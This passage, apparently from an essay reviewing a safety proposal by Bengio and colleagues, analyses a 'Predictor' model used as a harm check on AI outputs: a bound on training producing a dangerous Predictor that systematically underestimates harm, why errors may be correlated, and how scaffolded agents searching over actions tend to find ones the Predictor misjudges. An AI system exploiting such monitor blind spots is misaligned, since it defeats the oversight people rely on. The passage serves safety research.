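The same Predictor supplies these estimates, so the check fails if the Predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with this check in place would still raise the probability of a specified harm above a set limit. They consider harms that would require many mistaken safety judgements, all erring in the same direction.

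Their main theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands according to their training error. Let $R$ be the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply the proportion in a band. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C\,R.$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of $C$ and $R$, so the argument depends mainly on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because dangerous Predictors need a rare pattern of errors that nothing in training rewards. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly, and that experiments could refute a low estimate of $R$ but not confirm one.

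To show how small $R$ might be, they imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm on a large scale, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A single mistaken idea about what harms people could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. If one Predictor in a thousand in some band had such an idea, $R$ would be at least 0.001. The bands that matter most contain only Predictors with low error, which are extremely rare among untrained networks. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that strong prediction requires planning, planners may be common in those bands even though they are rare overall.

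The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues give a simpler argument for anyone who doubts that $C$ is small. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the ideal Bayesian answers, and the system will be safe if a check based on those answers is good enough. This argument does not show that a Predictor still far from the ideal is safe.

### When the surroundings supply the goal

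A user can turn a predictor into part of an agent by having it predict what an expert would do next and then doing that. The user is then pursuing the expert's goals, even though the predictor may have none of its own. A short program can do something similar by listing possible actions, using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal, carrying out the best one and repeating. Bengio and colleagues accept that a whole system may be an agent even if its Predictor isn't.

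*AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind. A scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor estimates their consequences. The developer can read the goal and block an action. However, like a planner with a learned world model, a program that searches for the action with the best forecast will tend to find actions that the Predictor misjudges, including some that are more dangerous than predicted.

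Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the check allows each action to add just under 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, and the effects add up. After 500 actions, the probability of a disaster could have risen from 0.01% to nearly 1.5%, even though every action passed the check. Bengio and colleagues note that designers must control the total risk separately, for example by giving the system a fixed risk budget for all its actions. They leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.
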